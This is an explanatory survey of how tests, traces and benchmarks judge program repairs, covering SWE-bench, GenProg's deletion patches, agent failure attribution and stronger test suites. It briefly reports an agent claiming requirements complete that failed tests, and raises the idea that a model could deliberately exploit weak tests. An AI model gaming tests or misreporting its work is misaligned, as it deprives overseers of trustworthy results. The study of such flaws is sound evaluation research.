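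A reference program also helps catch wrong output that causes no crash. A program that prints 7 instead of 12 and then ends normally leaves no failure trace, but comparing its output with that of a GCC-compiled copy exposes the error. The comparison doesn't give a line number, though, and it can't detect a bug that the new compiler shares with GCC. Researchers have found many GCC bugs with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. The C language also leaves some behaviour to each compiler, so the comparison can reject a correct compiler whose programs produce different output from GCC's.

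### How often the trace leads to the fix

The best direct count of how often a stack trace names the code that needs changing comes from Schröter and colleagues, who searched the Eclipse bug database up to October 2006. They found 3,940 fixed bugs with a stack trace in the report and an identifiable fix. In 2,321 of these, or 59 percent, the developers had changed at least one function named in a trace. The topmost changed function was first in the trace for 40 percent of the 2,321, and among the first six for 80 percent.

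Across all 3,940 bugs, the developers changed the function where the program stopped in only about 24 percent of cases, and in 41 percent they changed nothing listed in the trace. Traces still narrow the search a great deal, since the median trace had 25 entries and Eclipse has many thousands of functions.

Bugs fixed in a function from the trace had a median lifetime of 2.7 days, against 4.1 days for the other bugs with traces. This difference doesn't prove that the trace saved time, since a bug close to the point of the crash may be easier to fix. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey with 466 responses, in which most developers considered steps to reproduce the bug, stack traces and test cases helpful. Users found these items the hardest to provide.

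### Agents with and without execution

A coding agent can produce its own traces by running the program, but this helps less than one might expect. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects. The agents attempted each task with free use of tests and scripts, then again under instructions not to run any, on machines without the other software that the projects needed. Claude Code fixed 131 bugs with execution and 127 without it, while OpenAI's Codex fixed 148 and 147. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Without execution, Claude Code also took about half as long and used less than half as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

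Part of the explanation is that the agents rarely needed help finding the fault. On tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without executing code, it edited the right file about 97 percent of the time with execution and 98 percent without. Only 49 percent of its attempts to reproduce those bugs gave it useful information, such as a file name or line number. The rest ended in test environment errors or uninformative messages.

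Running tests after an edit could falsely reassure the agents, because they had chosen tests that did not cover what the benchmark's tests covered. Among the bugs that an agent tested but failed to fix in either condition, its own tests passed at least once in 81 percent of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex.

The experiment does not show that traces are useless. The bugs and their fixes had been public for years, so a model may have partly memorized where a fix belongs and need a trace less. Lin and colleagues found that most patches differed between the two conditions, which is evidence against word-for-word recall but doesn't rule out a vague memory of the right file. They also tried a small open model with an earlier training cutoff, but it fixed only 20 of the 200 bugs in each condition, too few to draw a conclusion. When they blocked test commands outright on 100 of the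 tasks, Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 with free execution, so a modest benefit remains possible. The tasks were also mostly small repairs for which someone had already described the problem in words, whereas nobody could have told Carlini's agents which kernel file their compiler had mistranslated.

The quality of the tests may matter more than whether an agent can run them. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests and a second revises its repair until they pass, without being able to change them. On SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the same repair agent solved 61.2 percent without such tests, 57.3 percent with tests from an untrained version of the test-writing agent, and 65.3 percent with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. A test that wrongly rejects a correct repair can make the agent spoil it, and the trace the agent receives will look like any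 other.

### The decisive mistake in an agent's transcript

When an agent fails at a task, it leaves a transcript of its messages and actions. Engineers who want to improve the agent need to know where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 transcripts of failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions that often required web research. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, about 27 minutes per transcript, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

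The researchers then asked language models to find the same steps. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases. A different method was best at finding the exact step, but it was right in only 14.2 percent of cases, while random guessing would average about 12 percent.

In one method, a form of bisection, the model read the transcript, decided which half contained the mistake, and repeated this on the chosen half. It found the right step in 6.9 percent of the longer transcripts. In the kernel search, an experiment shows which half to keep each time, but here the model has only its own judgment. Half of the longer transcripts have more than 32 steps and need at least five halvings, so even a model that chose correctly 80 percent of the time would get all five right only 33 percent of the time.

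Later results on these transcripts are much better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first have a model map which steps used information from earlier ones. The model then picks up to four steps that may have caused the failure and judges whether correcting each would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to find the step. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in which each approach found the exact step.

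| Approach | Short transcripts (up to 10 steps) | Longer transcripts (5 to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o with a map of the errors (Liao and colleagues) | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0 | 39.3 |

The last two rows appear to rest on only 63 short and 28 longer transcripts, so the two models differ by a single transcript on the longer ones. The method with the map includes hand-written rules about which agent to hold responsible, and some of its gain may come from matching the habits of the people who labelled this collection.

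Some of the remaining errors may be due to the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the transcripts and considered the label uncertain in 14. In some of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and a second carried it out badly. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. Researchers also disagree on how to define the step that caused the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assign the failure to a fact-checking agent if it lets through a fact that another agent invented, because until then the run could still have succeeded.

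Chen and colleagues also show that a fuller record helps a model find the decisive step in a failure. A model found that step in 17 percent of their transcripts when it could read only the agents' outputs, in 30 percent when it could also see what each agent had received and how the system was set up, and in 33 percent when it could re-run parts of the failed attempt. The collection includes 44 failures of SWE-agent, which repairs code. The decisive step was no easier to find in these, and re-running raised the number of correct answers only from 13 to 15.

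A programmer who suspects a function can change it, rerun the failing test and learn within minutes whether the suspicion was right. Ma and colleagues apply the same approach to agent transcripts. Their system changes an instruction or plan at the suspected step, keeps everything before it and lets the agents continue from there. This turned 18 percent of failures into successes on one set of web tasks and 28 percent on another. It confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 percent of the suspicions and left the rest undecided. Because agents may act differently each time they run, one success after a change is weaker evidence than a kernel that starts.

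Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Each began as a successful run into which a known error was inserted, and only runs that then failed were kept. The decisive step is therefore certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes on its own.

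## Test suites: one SWE-bench task from bug report to verdict

SWE-bench, which supplied the tasks for several of the repair experiments above, grades each repair with tests that the agent has not seen. One of its shortest tasks, django__django-11099, illustrates the whole process. It is named after pull request 11099 to Django, a framework for building websites in Python. A pull request is a patch that someone proposes for a project's maintainers to merge or reject.

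### A username that ends in a newline

In 2019 a user reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line of text. On a web page such a name looks the same as the name without the newline, so one person could pass for another. The fault was in two validators, small classes that check a name before Django stores it. One permits only English letters and the other permits letters from any alphabet, but both used the same pattern:

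```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The caret marks the start of the text. The square brackets list the permitted characters, with `\w` standing for letters, digits and the underscore, and the plus sign after the brackets means one or more of them. In Python, the dollar sign matches at the end of the text and also just before a newline that is the last character, though many programmers assume it matches only at the end.

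Suppose the name is "anna" followed by a newline. Python matches the four letters and stops at the newline, which is not in the brackets. The dollar sign then matches because only a final newline remains, so the search succeeds. The validator checks only that the search succeeded, not that the match covered the whole name, so it accepts the name with its newline.

The marker `\Z` matches only at the very end. With `\Z` in the pattern, Python takes the four letters, finds that a character is still left, tries again with fewer letters and gives up. The maintainers merged this fix:

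```diff
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'

 class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

In Perl and Java, `\Z` also matches before a final newline, so a reviewer used to those languages might think this patch is wrong, but they could quickly find out by running a test.

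The agent gets the bug report and a copy of Django from just before the fix. The report contains most of the answer, a suggested pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`. Here `\A` means the same as the caret in the merged patch, so an agent that copies the suggestion passes even though its patch is different.

### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* tasks from work that projects had already finished. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407. Each contained a description of a problem, a solution the maintainers had accepted and, in most cases, tests by someone who knew the code.

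A script then split each pull request into two patches. Changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path became the test patch, and the rest became the reference patch. In the Django task, the test patch takes the two lists of names that the validators must reject and adds a name with a trailing newline to each.

SWE-bench ran the tests in the changed files twice, first on the old code and then with the reference patch applied. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and those that passed both times are regression tests. SWE-bench dropped every candidate that would not install or run, or that had no fail-to-pass test. It also dropped tasks whose tests called a function that only the reference patch introduced, because an agent could not guess the function's name. That left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django. The median task has one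 fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

Grading repeats the second run with the agent's patch in place of the reference patch. A patch that does not fit the code scores zero, which in 2023 was the fate of more than half the patches from Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure. For the Django task, three possible patches give these results:

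| Test | Empty patch | Only the English-letter pattern changed | Both patterns changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_ascii_validator` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `test_unicode_validator` | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Password tests in the same file | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Verdict | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |

Both kinds of test are necessary. For the leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, the test for 1900 is a fail-to-pass test, and the tests for 2023 and 2024 are regression tests. An agent that changes nothing passes both regression tests. An agent that makes the function always return False passes the test for 1900 but fails the one for 2024.

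The rule that every test must pass is needed because partial credit would reward patches that don't fix the bug. In the median task, an empty patch would pass 51 of 52 tests, or 98 percent. An agent that changed only the English-letter pattern in Django would fail just one test, but most sites would still have the bug because Django uses the other validator by default.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so its regression tests can miss damage to other parts of the project. Both username validators inherit their search from a class that many other validators also use. An agent could fix usernames by making that class require a match of the whole text, but this would break any validator that looks for something like a digit somewhere in a longer text. The patch would still pass, because Django tests the shared class in another file, which SWE-bench does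 not run for this task. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a counterpart for other programming languages, runs a project's full test suite when it selects tasks and discards any pull request whose fix makes a passing test fail.

### Three reviewers for each task

A script can check that a test fails before a change and passes after it, but it takes judgment to decide whether the issue tells a programmer enough to write that change and whether the tests are fair. In 2024 OpenAI worked with experienced Python programmers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated how clearly the issue described the problem and whether the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI excluded a task if any of its three reviewers reported a serious problem.

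*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that this process flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Many tasks had both faults, and OpenAI removed 68.3 percent of the total. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, including the Django task, to make up SWE-bench Verified.

These percentages probably overstate how many tasks were defective. If each reviewer wrongly gave a serious mark to 10 percent of sound tasks, and the three erred independently, 27 percent of sound tasks would be removed. Losing them is reasonable if it makes the set cleaner, since the benchmark had tasks to spare. The ratings dealt mostly with tests that were too strict, and much less with tests too weak to catch a wrong patch. Later audits found both problems in the 500 tasks.

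### Getting the same verdict twice

The Django of 2019 needs a Python version and libraries from about that time. With current ones it might not start, and a correct patch would fail for reasons unrelated to usernames. Jimenez and colleagues therefore set up an environment by hand for each release of each project, with the Python version and libraries that release required. An environment for every task would have been more reliable but taken far more work, while one for the whole project would not have suited its older code.

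SWE-bench has since moved to containers, which also keep the operating system the same. Exact library version numbers, called pinned versions, let anyone rebuild the same container later. Professional engineers built the containers for Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor, but this is impractical for larger collections. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that their makers increasingly take the setup from the files a project uses to run its own tests on GitHub, the site that hosts it.

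A container does not hold everything fixed. A test that contains an expiry date starts to fail once that date has passed. One of the 12 projects is Requests, a library for fetching web pages, and its older tests contact an outside website, which may be slow or down. Other tests depend on which of two threads finishes first, so their results can change with the load on the machine. Programmers call tests with such random results flaky.

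Because every test must pass, even slightly unreliable tests can cause a correct patch to be rejected. Suppose that each of the 52 tests in a median task fails at random once in a thousand runs. A correct patch would then fail about 5 percent of the time. Over 500 such tasks, an agent that solved everything would lose about 25 by chance, which is more than the margin between many leading models. Rerunning the failed tests would recover nearly all of these, since a correct patch would rarely fail twice.

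A flaky test can do more lasting damage while the benchmark is being built. SWE-bench ran the tests once before applying the reference patch and once after. If an unrelated test failed the first time and passed the second, it entered the list of fail-to-pass tests. If it was the only test on that list, an empty patch would usually be graded as solving the task. Scale Labs has people check its tests for flakiness. Repeated runs also help, but a test that fails once in a thousand runs will pass all ten trial runs 99 percent of the time.

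### What it costs to run the tests

Building the environments takes a lot of computing. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) started from 29.5 million pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. Checking the candidates took 583,809 container builds at an average of 2.71 minutes each, or about 26,400 machine-hours. That is three years on one machine, or a little over a day on a thousand. The average is about 49 minutes for each task kept, and this work only has to be done once.

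Running the tests costs far less than running the model. Suppose that starting a container and running one task's tests takes two minutes on a machine that rents for 20 cents an hour. Grading one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would then take about 17 machine-hours and cost between three and four dollars. Figures in *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) give an average of about 3.15 million tokens per attempt for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, the 500 attempts would cost nearly $1,600.

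In training, the delay from running tests matters more than the price. In the simplest setup, the training program can't update the model until the slowest test suite in a batch of attempts finishes, and the expensive processors that run the model sit idle until then. Yao and colleagues call test execution an important bottleneck in training agents, but they don't quantify the delay.

One way to train a coding model without test results is to stop each attempt after a fixed number of steps and have a second model score how promising it looks, using a list of criteria for that task. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model trained this way, solved 51.6 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks left out of its training. The same model trained on complete attempts and real test results solved 49.7 percent. Training with the shortened attempts also used 52.7 percent fewer tokens.

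The experiment does not remove the need for tests, because the criteria came from earlier attempts that tests had graded. The predicted scores also ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the tests only about 60 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The reported saving is in tokens and probably comes from the shorter attempts, so it doesn't measure how much time the tests had been taking.

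### Tests passed and tasks completed

Some benchmarks report the share of tests passed next to the share of tasks completed, and the two can be far apart. Suppose that three agents each attempt five tasks with ten tests apiece:

| Tests passed in the five tasks | Share of tests passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 60% | 3 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60% | 0 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 90% | 0 |

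The agent in the last row has written the most working code but completed no tasks. This case is realistic. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives agents other agents' unfinished work to complete. In 88 of 165 such cases from one group of tasks, only one to three tests were still failing.

Longer tasks widen the difference. Each of Zeng and colleagues' 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request that the agent must carry out on top of its own earlier code. A task counts as solved only if every step passes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5 percent. Tasks average 8.3 steps, so an agent with an independent 82 percent chance of passing each step would get about the same result.

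The difference between tests passed and assignments completed is widest on a benchmark that imitates office work. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 real projects, each set in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and must find out the rest from colleagues and company records, some of which conflict. Of the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9 percent of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only 8 assignments, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8 percent but completed only 7 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*).

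These are much larger jobs than the Django fix. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files, and the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agents may have completed so few of the assignments because they didn't learn what to build, or because they knew and still left some part of it broken, which is enough to fail an assignment under the scoring rule.

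Xuan reports an experiment that helps separate them. Two models, Astra and Seed Evolving, received the complete requirements at the start. Both passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, but neither completed more assignments. Astra had missed 37 percent of the tests when it had to collect the requirements itself, so scattered requirements account for a little over two fifths of its missed tests and none of the assignments it failed to complete. The gap between the share of tests Astra passed and the share of assignments it completed grew from 55 percentage points to 71.

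The rule alone does not explain this result either. If Astra had failed tests at random, its original scores would fit assignments with five or six independent parts, since 0.629 to the power of 5.5 is about 0.08. Raising the pass rate to 79 percent should then have lifted completions to roughly 28 percent, but they stayed at 8 percent. Most assignments therefore seem to contain some part that Astra gets wrong even with full instructions, and under the rule, that one part fails the whole assignment. With only 8 completions among 101 assignments, a real improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but an improvement of 20 points probably would have shown up.

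Opus 5.5's failures divide in a similar way. Cornelißen reports that, of the failed tests the researchers could link to a requirement, 56 percent concerned one the agent already knew. The agent usually asked the right colleague, but it obtained only 64 percent of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. A language model played the colleagues and another classified the agent's behaviour, so real colleagues might produce a different split. The evidence on the agent's claims is firmer because it comes from the tests. Of the 826 requirements that Opus reported as complete, 255 failed.

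## Repairs that pass by removing behaviour: GenProg and its re-examination

SWE-bench counts a bug as fixed when every selected test passes. Researchers in automatic program repair used the same rule long before language models could write patches. One of their leading systems, GenProg, searched for patches by trial and error. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, for $7.32 each. Three years later, a group at MIT examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

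### How GenProg searched

The 105 bugs came from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The programs included the PHP and Python interpreters. Le Goues and colleagues found the bugs in the projects' histories, much as SWE-bench's tasks were later found, so each bug came with at least one fail-to-pass test and a set of regression tests.

To choose where to edit, GenProg recorded which statements each test ran. Statements that only failing tests reached got a weight of 1, other statements that some test reached got 0.1, and the rest got 0. GenProg then picked a statement at random by weight and, with equal probability, deleted it, inserted a copy of another statement before it, or replaced it with such a copy. Earlier versions could also swap two statements, but swaps succeeded up to ten times less often, so the 2012 version dropped them. GenProg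 copied statements only from the program it was repairing, because a program that does something wrong in one place often does it correctly in another.

GenProg kept 40 patches at a time. It ran each on the tests the original program failed and a tenth of the others, counted passes on the originally failing tests double, and favoured patches with higher scores. It then mixed the edits of pairs of patches and made one more random edit to each. It repeated this process until a patch passed every test, for at most ten generations. This imitation of breeding is called genetic programming. GenProg ran ten such searches in parallel for each bug.

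For most of the bugs, only one test failed. A patch either passed that test or did no better than the original program, so the score couldn't show whether patches were getting closer to a repair. RSRepair, a variant that makes random edits without breeding, reportedly found patches in fewer attempts.

Le Goues and colleagues compared two repairs in detail with the human versions. They said they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand, and that developers would need to check a patch before using it. Their figure of 55 therefore depended on the tests.

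### Most of the patches did not even pass

GenProg's developers had published 414 patches for the 55 bugs, because several searches often succeeded on the same bug. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, ran the patched programs on the original test inputs and compared the output with the correct output. Only 110 patches passed, and 37 of the 55 bugs had no patch that passed.

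GenProg had accepted the others because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, so a patched program could produce a ruined image and still pass if it ended normally. GenProg accepted 137 wrong libtiff patches out of 155 in this way.

The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the script that was supposed to detect it. When a program ends, the operating system reports a 16-bit number, with the exit code in the upper eight bits and the type of crash, if any, in the lower eight. GenProg checked only the upper eight bits. These equal 1 when the script exits with code 1 to report a failed test, which gives 256. But a script that crashes on a memory error gives 11, whose upper eight bits equal 0, so GenProg counted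 the crash as a success.

Qi and colleagues judged five of the 110 patches that passed correct. Their result does not depend on opinion, because they had a test that exposed the error in every wrong patch, and the developers' versions passed the new tests that Qi and colleagues wrote. They also found that 104 of the 110 patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or making a function return or the program exit early.

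They then built Kali, a system that can only remove behaviour. It deletes code, forces a condition to always be true or false, or makes a function return early. Kali had fewer than 1,700 possible patches for each bug, while GenProg and its relatives apparently had tens of thousands. The table includes RSRepair and AE, another system based on GenProg.

| System | Bugs tried | Reported as repaired | With a patch that passes | With a correct patch |
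|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | | 27 | 3 |

RSRepair's developers had tested it only on bugs that GenProg was supposed to have fixed, and Qi and colleagues checked only its first five patches for each bug. Kali did at least as well as the other three systems, but Qi and colleagues didn't recommend it for repairing programs. They suggested using its patches as hints, because these often changed the same line as the program developers' own fixes.

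### One deletion patch

One of the bugs was in fbc, a BASIC compiler. A check meant to prevent a buffer overflow was too strict and rejected valid input. The following C code is a simplified version of such a bug. The array `name` has room for eight characters, so the limit should be 8 instead of 6.

```c
if (length > 6)
    return -1;
memcpy(name, text, length);
return 0;
```

Suppose the project has two tests, one with a three-character text and one with a seven-character text. Both pass only if the function stores the text and returns 0. The second test fails. The line `return -1;` runs only in that test, so GenProg gives it a weight of 1 and every other line 0.1. If GenProg deletes the line, both tests pass.

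| Length of text | Tested? | Original code | After the deletion | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Stores it | Stores it | Stores it |
| 7 | Yes | Refuses it | Stores it | Stores it |
| 20 | No | Refuses it | Writes 12 characters past the end | Refuses it |

GenProg was quite likely to try such a deletion. The statement weights in a program added up to 110 on average, so it would pick a given statement of weight 1 about once in 110 edits and delete it about once in 330. Ten searches, each with ten generations of 40 patches, make about 4,000 edits, enough to try that deletion about 12 times. GenProg could not make the correct repair, changing 6 to 8, because it could only move whole statements and would have needed to find the right check, with the same variable names, elsewhere in the program. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 human changes in which only 3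 to 17 percent could have been assembled from existing lines.

The real patches for the fbc bug removed the check and allowed the overflow. Patches for a libtiff bug brought back a security hole from 2006 that let a remote attacker run code. Others left gzip, a compression program, unable to decompress ordinary files. In each case, the tests included the input that triggered the bug but no input that needed the deleted code.

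Deletion is sometimes the right repair. Qi and colleagues counted 36 of the 105 "bugs" as deliberate changes in what a program should do. In one of them, Python's developers had decided to stop accepting two-digit years, and GenProg correctly deleted the code that handled them. Le Goues and colleagues had examined that patch and one other in detail. The other came from a run in which a person had specified where GenProg should search, so neither was typical of the 414 patches.

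### Better tests produced no repairs

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated the searches that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches, for two bugs, and all of them were wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches.

The better tests rejected wrong patches that had previously passed, but they could not help GenProg find repairs it was unable to express. SPR, a later system that can also write new conditions, had correct patches among its candidates for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016), also from MIT, repeats the count for GenProg of 2 correct repairs and 16 that only pass the tests.

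A different group tried the approach on Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes running new versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third system, on 224 bugs. According to Qi and colleagues, only 8 of the 42 patches that passed were clearly correct. Only one analyst judged each patch, so that number is less certain than the MIT counts.

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, commented on a draft of the MIT paper, and Qi and colleagues understood that the GenProg team was already correcting the test scripts. The project's page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, nevertheless gives the result as 55 of 105. Claire Le Goues, first author of the 2012 paper, also helped run a stricter test of GenProg's patches.

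### Grading repairs with held-out tests

In that experiment, Smith, Barr and colleagues gave GenProg one set of tests to work with and graded its patches with another. Their 2015 paper, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, uses 998 faulty programs that students wrote for six assignments in a beginners' course. The instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment. Most of the other set came from running KLEE on a correct solution. KLEE analyses a program and generates inputs to reach all its branches.

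GenProg found patches for 466 of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. By definition, these patches passed all the tests GenProg had used, but the median patch passed 75 percent of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Students' own final versions also failed held-out tests, and the difference between them and GenProg's patches was not statistically significant.

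With the roles reversed, so that GenProg worked with KLEE's tests and the instructor's tests did the grading, the patches were much worse. One assignment asked for the middle value of three numbers. A student's program was right for five of the six possible orders, and failed only when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. GenProg's patch began like this:

```c
if (n1 == n2 || n1 == n3 || (n3 < n1 && n1 < n2))
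    return n1;
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The patch dropped a condition that had recognised the first number as the middle one, and made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of KLEE's six tests has a second number smaller than the first. Its input is 2, 0, 1, and the third number is the middle one. The patched program passes all six tests, but it returns 8 for 6, 2, 8 and 2 for 8, 6, 2. It is right for four of the six possible orders, one fewer than before the repair.

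Smith and colleagues also tried running several patches for the same bug and taking the most common answer. This hardly helped, because the patches were too similar. The programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the percentages may not carry over to large software. The experiment still changed how researchers measured repair systems. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), before the experiment appeared, researchers had seldom checked whether patches were correct. In 2025, the conference that published the MIT paper honoured Qi and colleagues with a talk for its most influential paper.

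### The chance that every test misses an error

Suppose a wrong program gives wrong output on a fraction *p* of inputs, and someone tests it on *n* inputs chosen independently and at random. Each test misses the error with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an error occurs on one input in a thousand, *p* is 0.001. Ten tests miss it 99 percent of the time, and 1,000 tests miss it about 37 percent of the time. Getting the chance of missing it below 5 percent takes about 3,000 tests.

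Rare errors don't explain why GenProg's deletions passed their tests, though. The patched middle-value program is wrong for a third of all orders, so six random orders would all miss the error only about 9 percent of the time. KLEE's tests missed it because KLEE chose inputs to reach every branch of a correct solution, and several of them contain equal numbers. Similarly, a patch that removes a feature may fail on much of what users do and still pass hundreds of tests if none of them uses the feature. The formula applies only when the tests resemble real use and check the output. If a script checks only the exit code, adding inputs helps little.

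### Why a wide search needs stronger tests

The chance that a passing program is correct depends on the candidates as well as the tests. Let *c* be the share of candidates that are correct, *a* the share of wrong candidates that the tests accept, and *r* the share of correct candidates that they reject. Among the programs that pass, the share that is correct is

*c*(1 − *r*) / (*c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*)

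The fraction divides the number of correct programs that pass by the number of all programs that pass. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is correct, and that the tests accept every correct program and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Of the 595 passing programs, 100 are correct, or about 17 percent.

If a programmer's patches are right 80 percent of the time, nearly 99 percent of those that pass the same tests are correct. A project's tests can therefore work well for its own developers but fail badly as a filter for a machine that tries thousands of edits. To raise the share of the machine's passing patches that are correct from 17 percent to 67 percent, the tests would have to accept only one wrong program in 200 instead of one in 20.

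A search is most misleading when none of its candidates is correct, as was probably true for most of GenProg's bugs. If it tries *N* wrong candidates, and each passes independently with probability *a*, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ. Even if the tests reject 999 of every 1,000 wrong programs, a search through 4,000 of them has about a 98 percent chance of finding one that passes, which GenProg would then report as a repair. Real candidates are not independent, since many are near copies, so the true figure may be lower. But a search that uses test results to choose its next candidates moves towards programs that pass, whether or not they are correct. GenProg did this without reading the tests, but a language model that can read them may also exploit them deliberately.

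### More tests for language models

Language models produce correct candidates far more often than GenProg did, but weak tests inflate their scores too. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short Python problems with fewer than eight tests each on average. In 2023 the EvalPlus project raised that average to more than 700 by generating new inputs and taking the expected outputs from corrected reference solutions. On the expanded tests, GPT-4's score fell from about 88 to 76 percent.

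One problem asks for the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution was essentially this:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line sorts the shared elements correctly. The third turns them into a set, which does not keep their order, and back into a list. If the shared elements are 1, 2 and 3, the standard version of Python happens to return them in order, but for 1, 6 and 8 it returns 8, 1, 6. HumanEval's few tests used only numbers that came out in order.

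EvalPlus also shows the effect of a wider search. The largest relative drop was about 29 percent for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passes, and about 19 percent for scores based on a single random attempt. The project also found mistakes in about a tenth of HumanEval's reference solutions, so the oracle needed checking too.

Programming competitions have much harder problems, and their websites often keep some tests secret, so researchers who collect the problems for training may get only a few tests for each. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind AlphaCode, a model for such problems, inspected solutions that had passed about 12 tests per problem and found 62 percent of them wrong. The team then made new inputs by altering existing ones, and kept those for which known correct programs gave the same output. With about 200 tests per problem, only 4 percent of the passing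 solutions it inspected were wrong, although many others were too slow for a real contest.

Two collections from 2025, CodeContests+ and HardTests, use language models to write programs that generate test inputs. These inputs can be large enough to make slow solutions run out of time, but they can also break the problem's rules. If a problem promises at most 1,000 numbers and a generated test has 2,000, a correct program may crash on it, which is a false reject. CodeContests+ therefore uses a second program to check that each input obeys the rules.

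Competition websites also hold large archives of past submissions that they have already judged right or wrong. Researchers can run new tests on these submissions to estimate both *a* and *r* directly. A bug in a project like Django usually has one reference patch and no such archive, so the tests in SWE-bench Verified are harder to strengthen.

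## Tests that accept wrong patches: SWE-bench Verified under stronger tests

Researchers can look for wrong patches that SWE-bench has accepted by running an agent's patch and the reference patch on the same input and comparing how the two programs behave. Any difference is one that the old tests missed, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Three projects have used this comparison to re-examine patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the share they rejected or judged wrong ranged from about 1 percent to 20 percent.

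### Patches that behave differently from the reference

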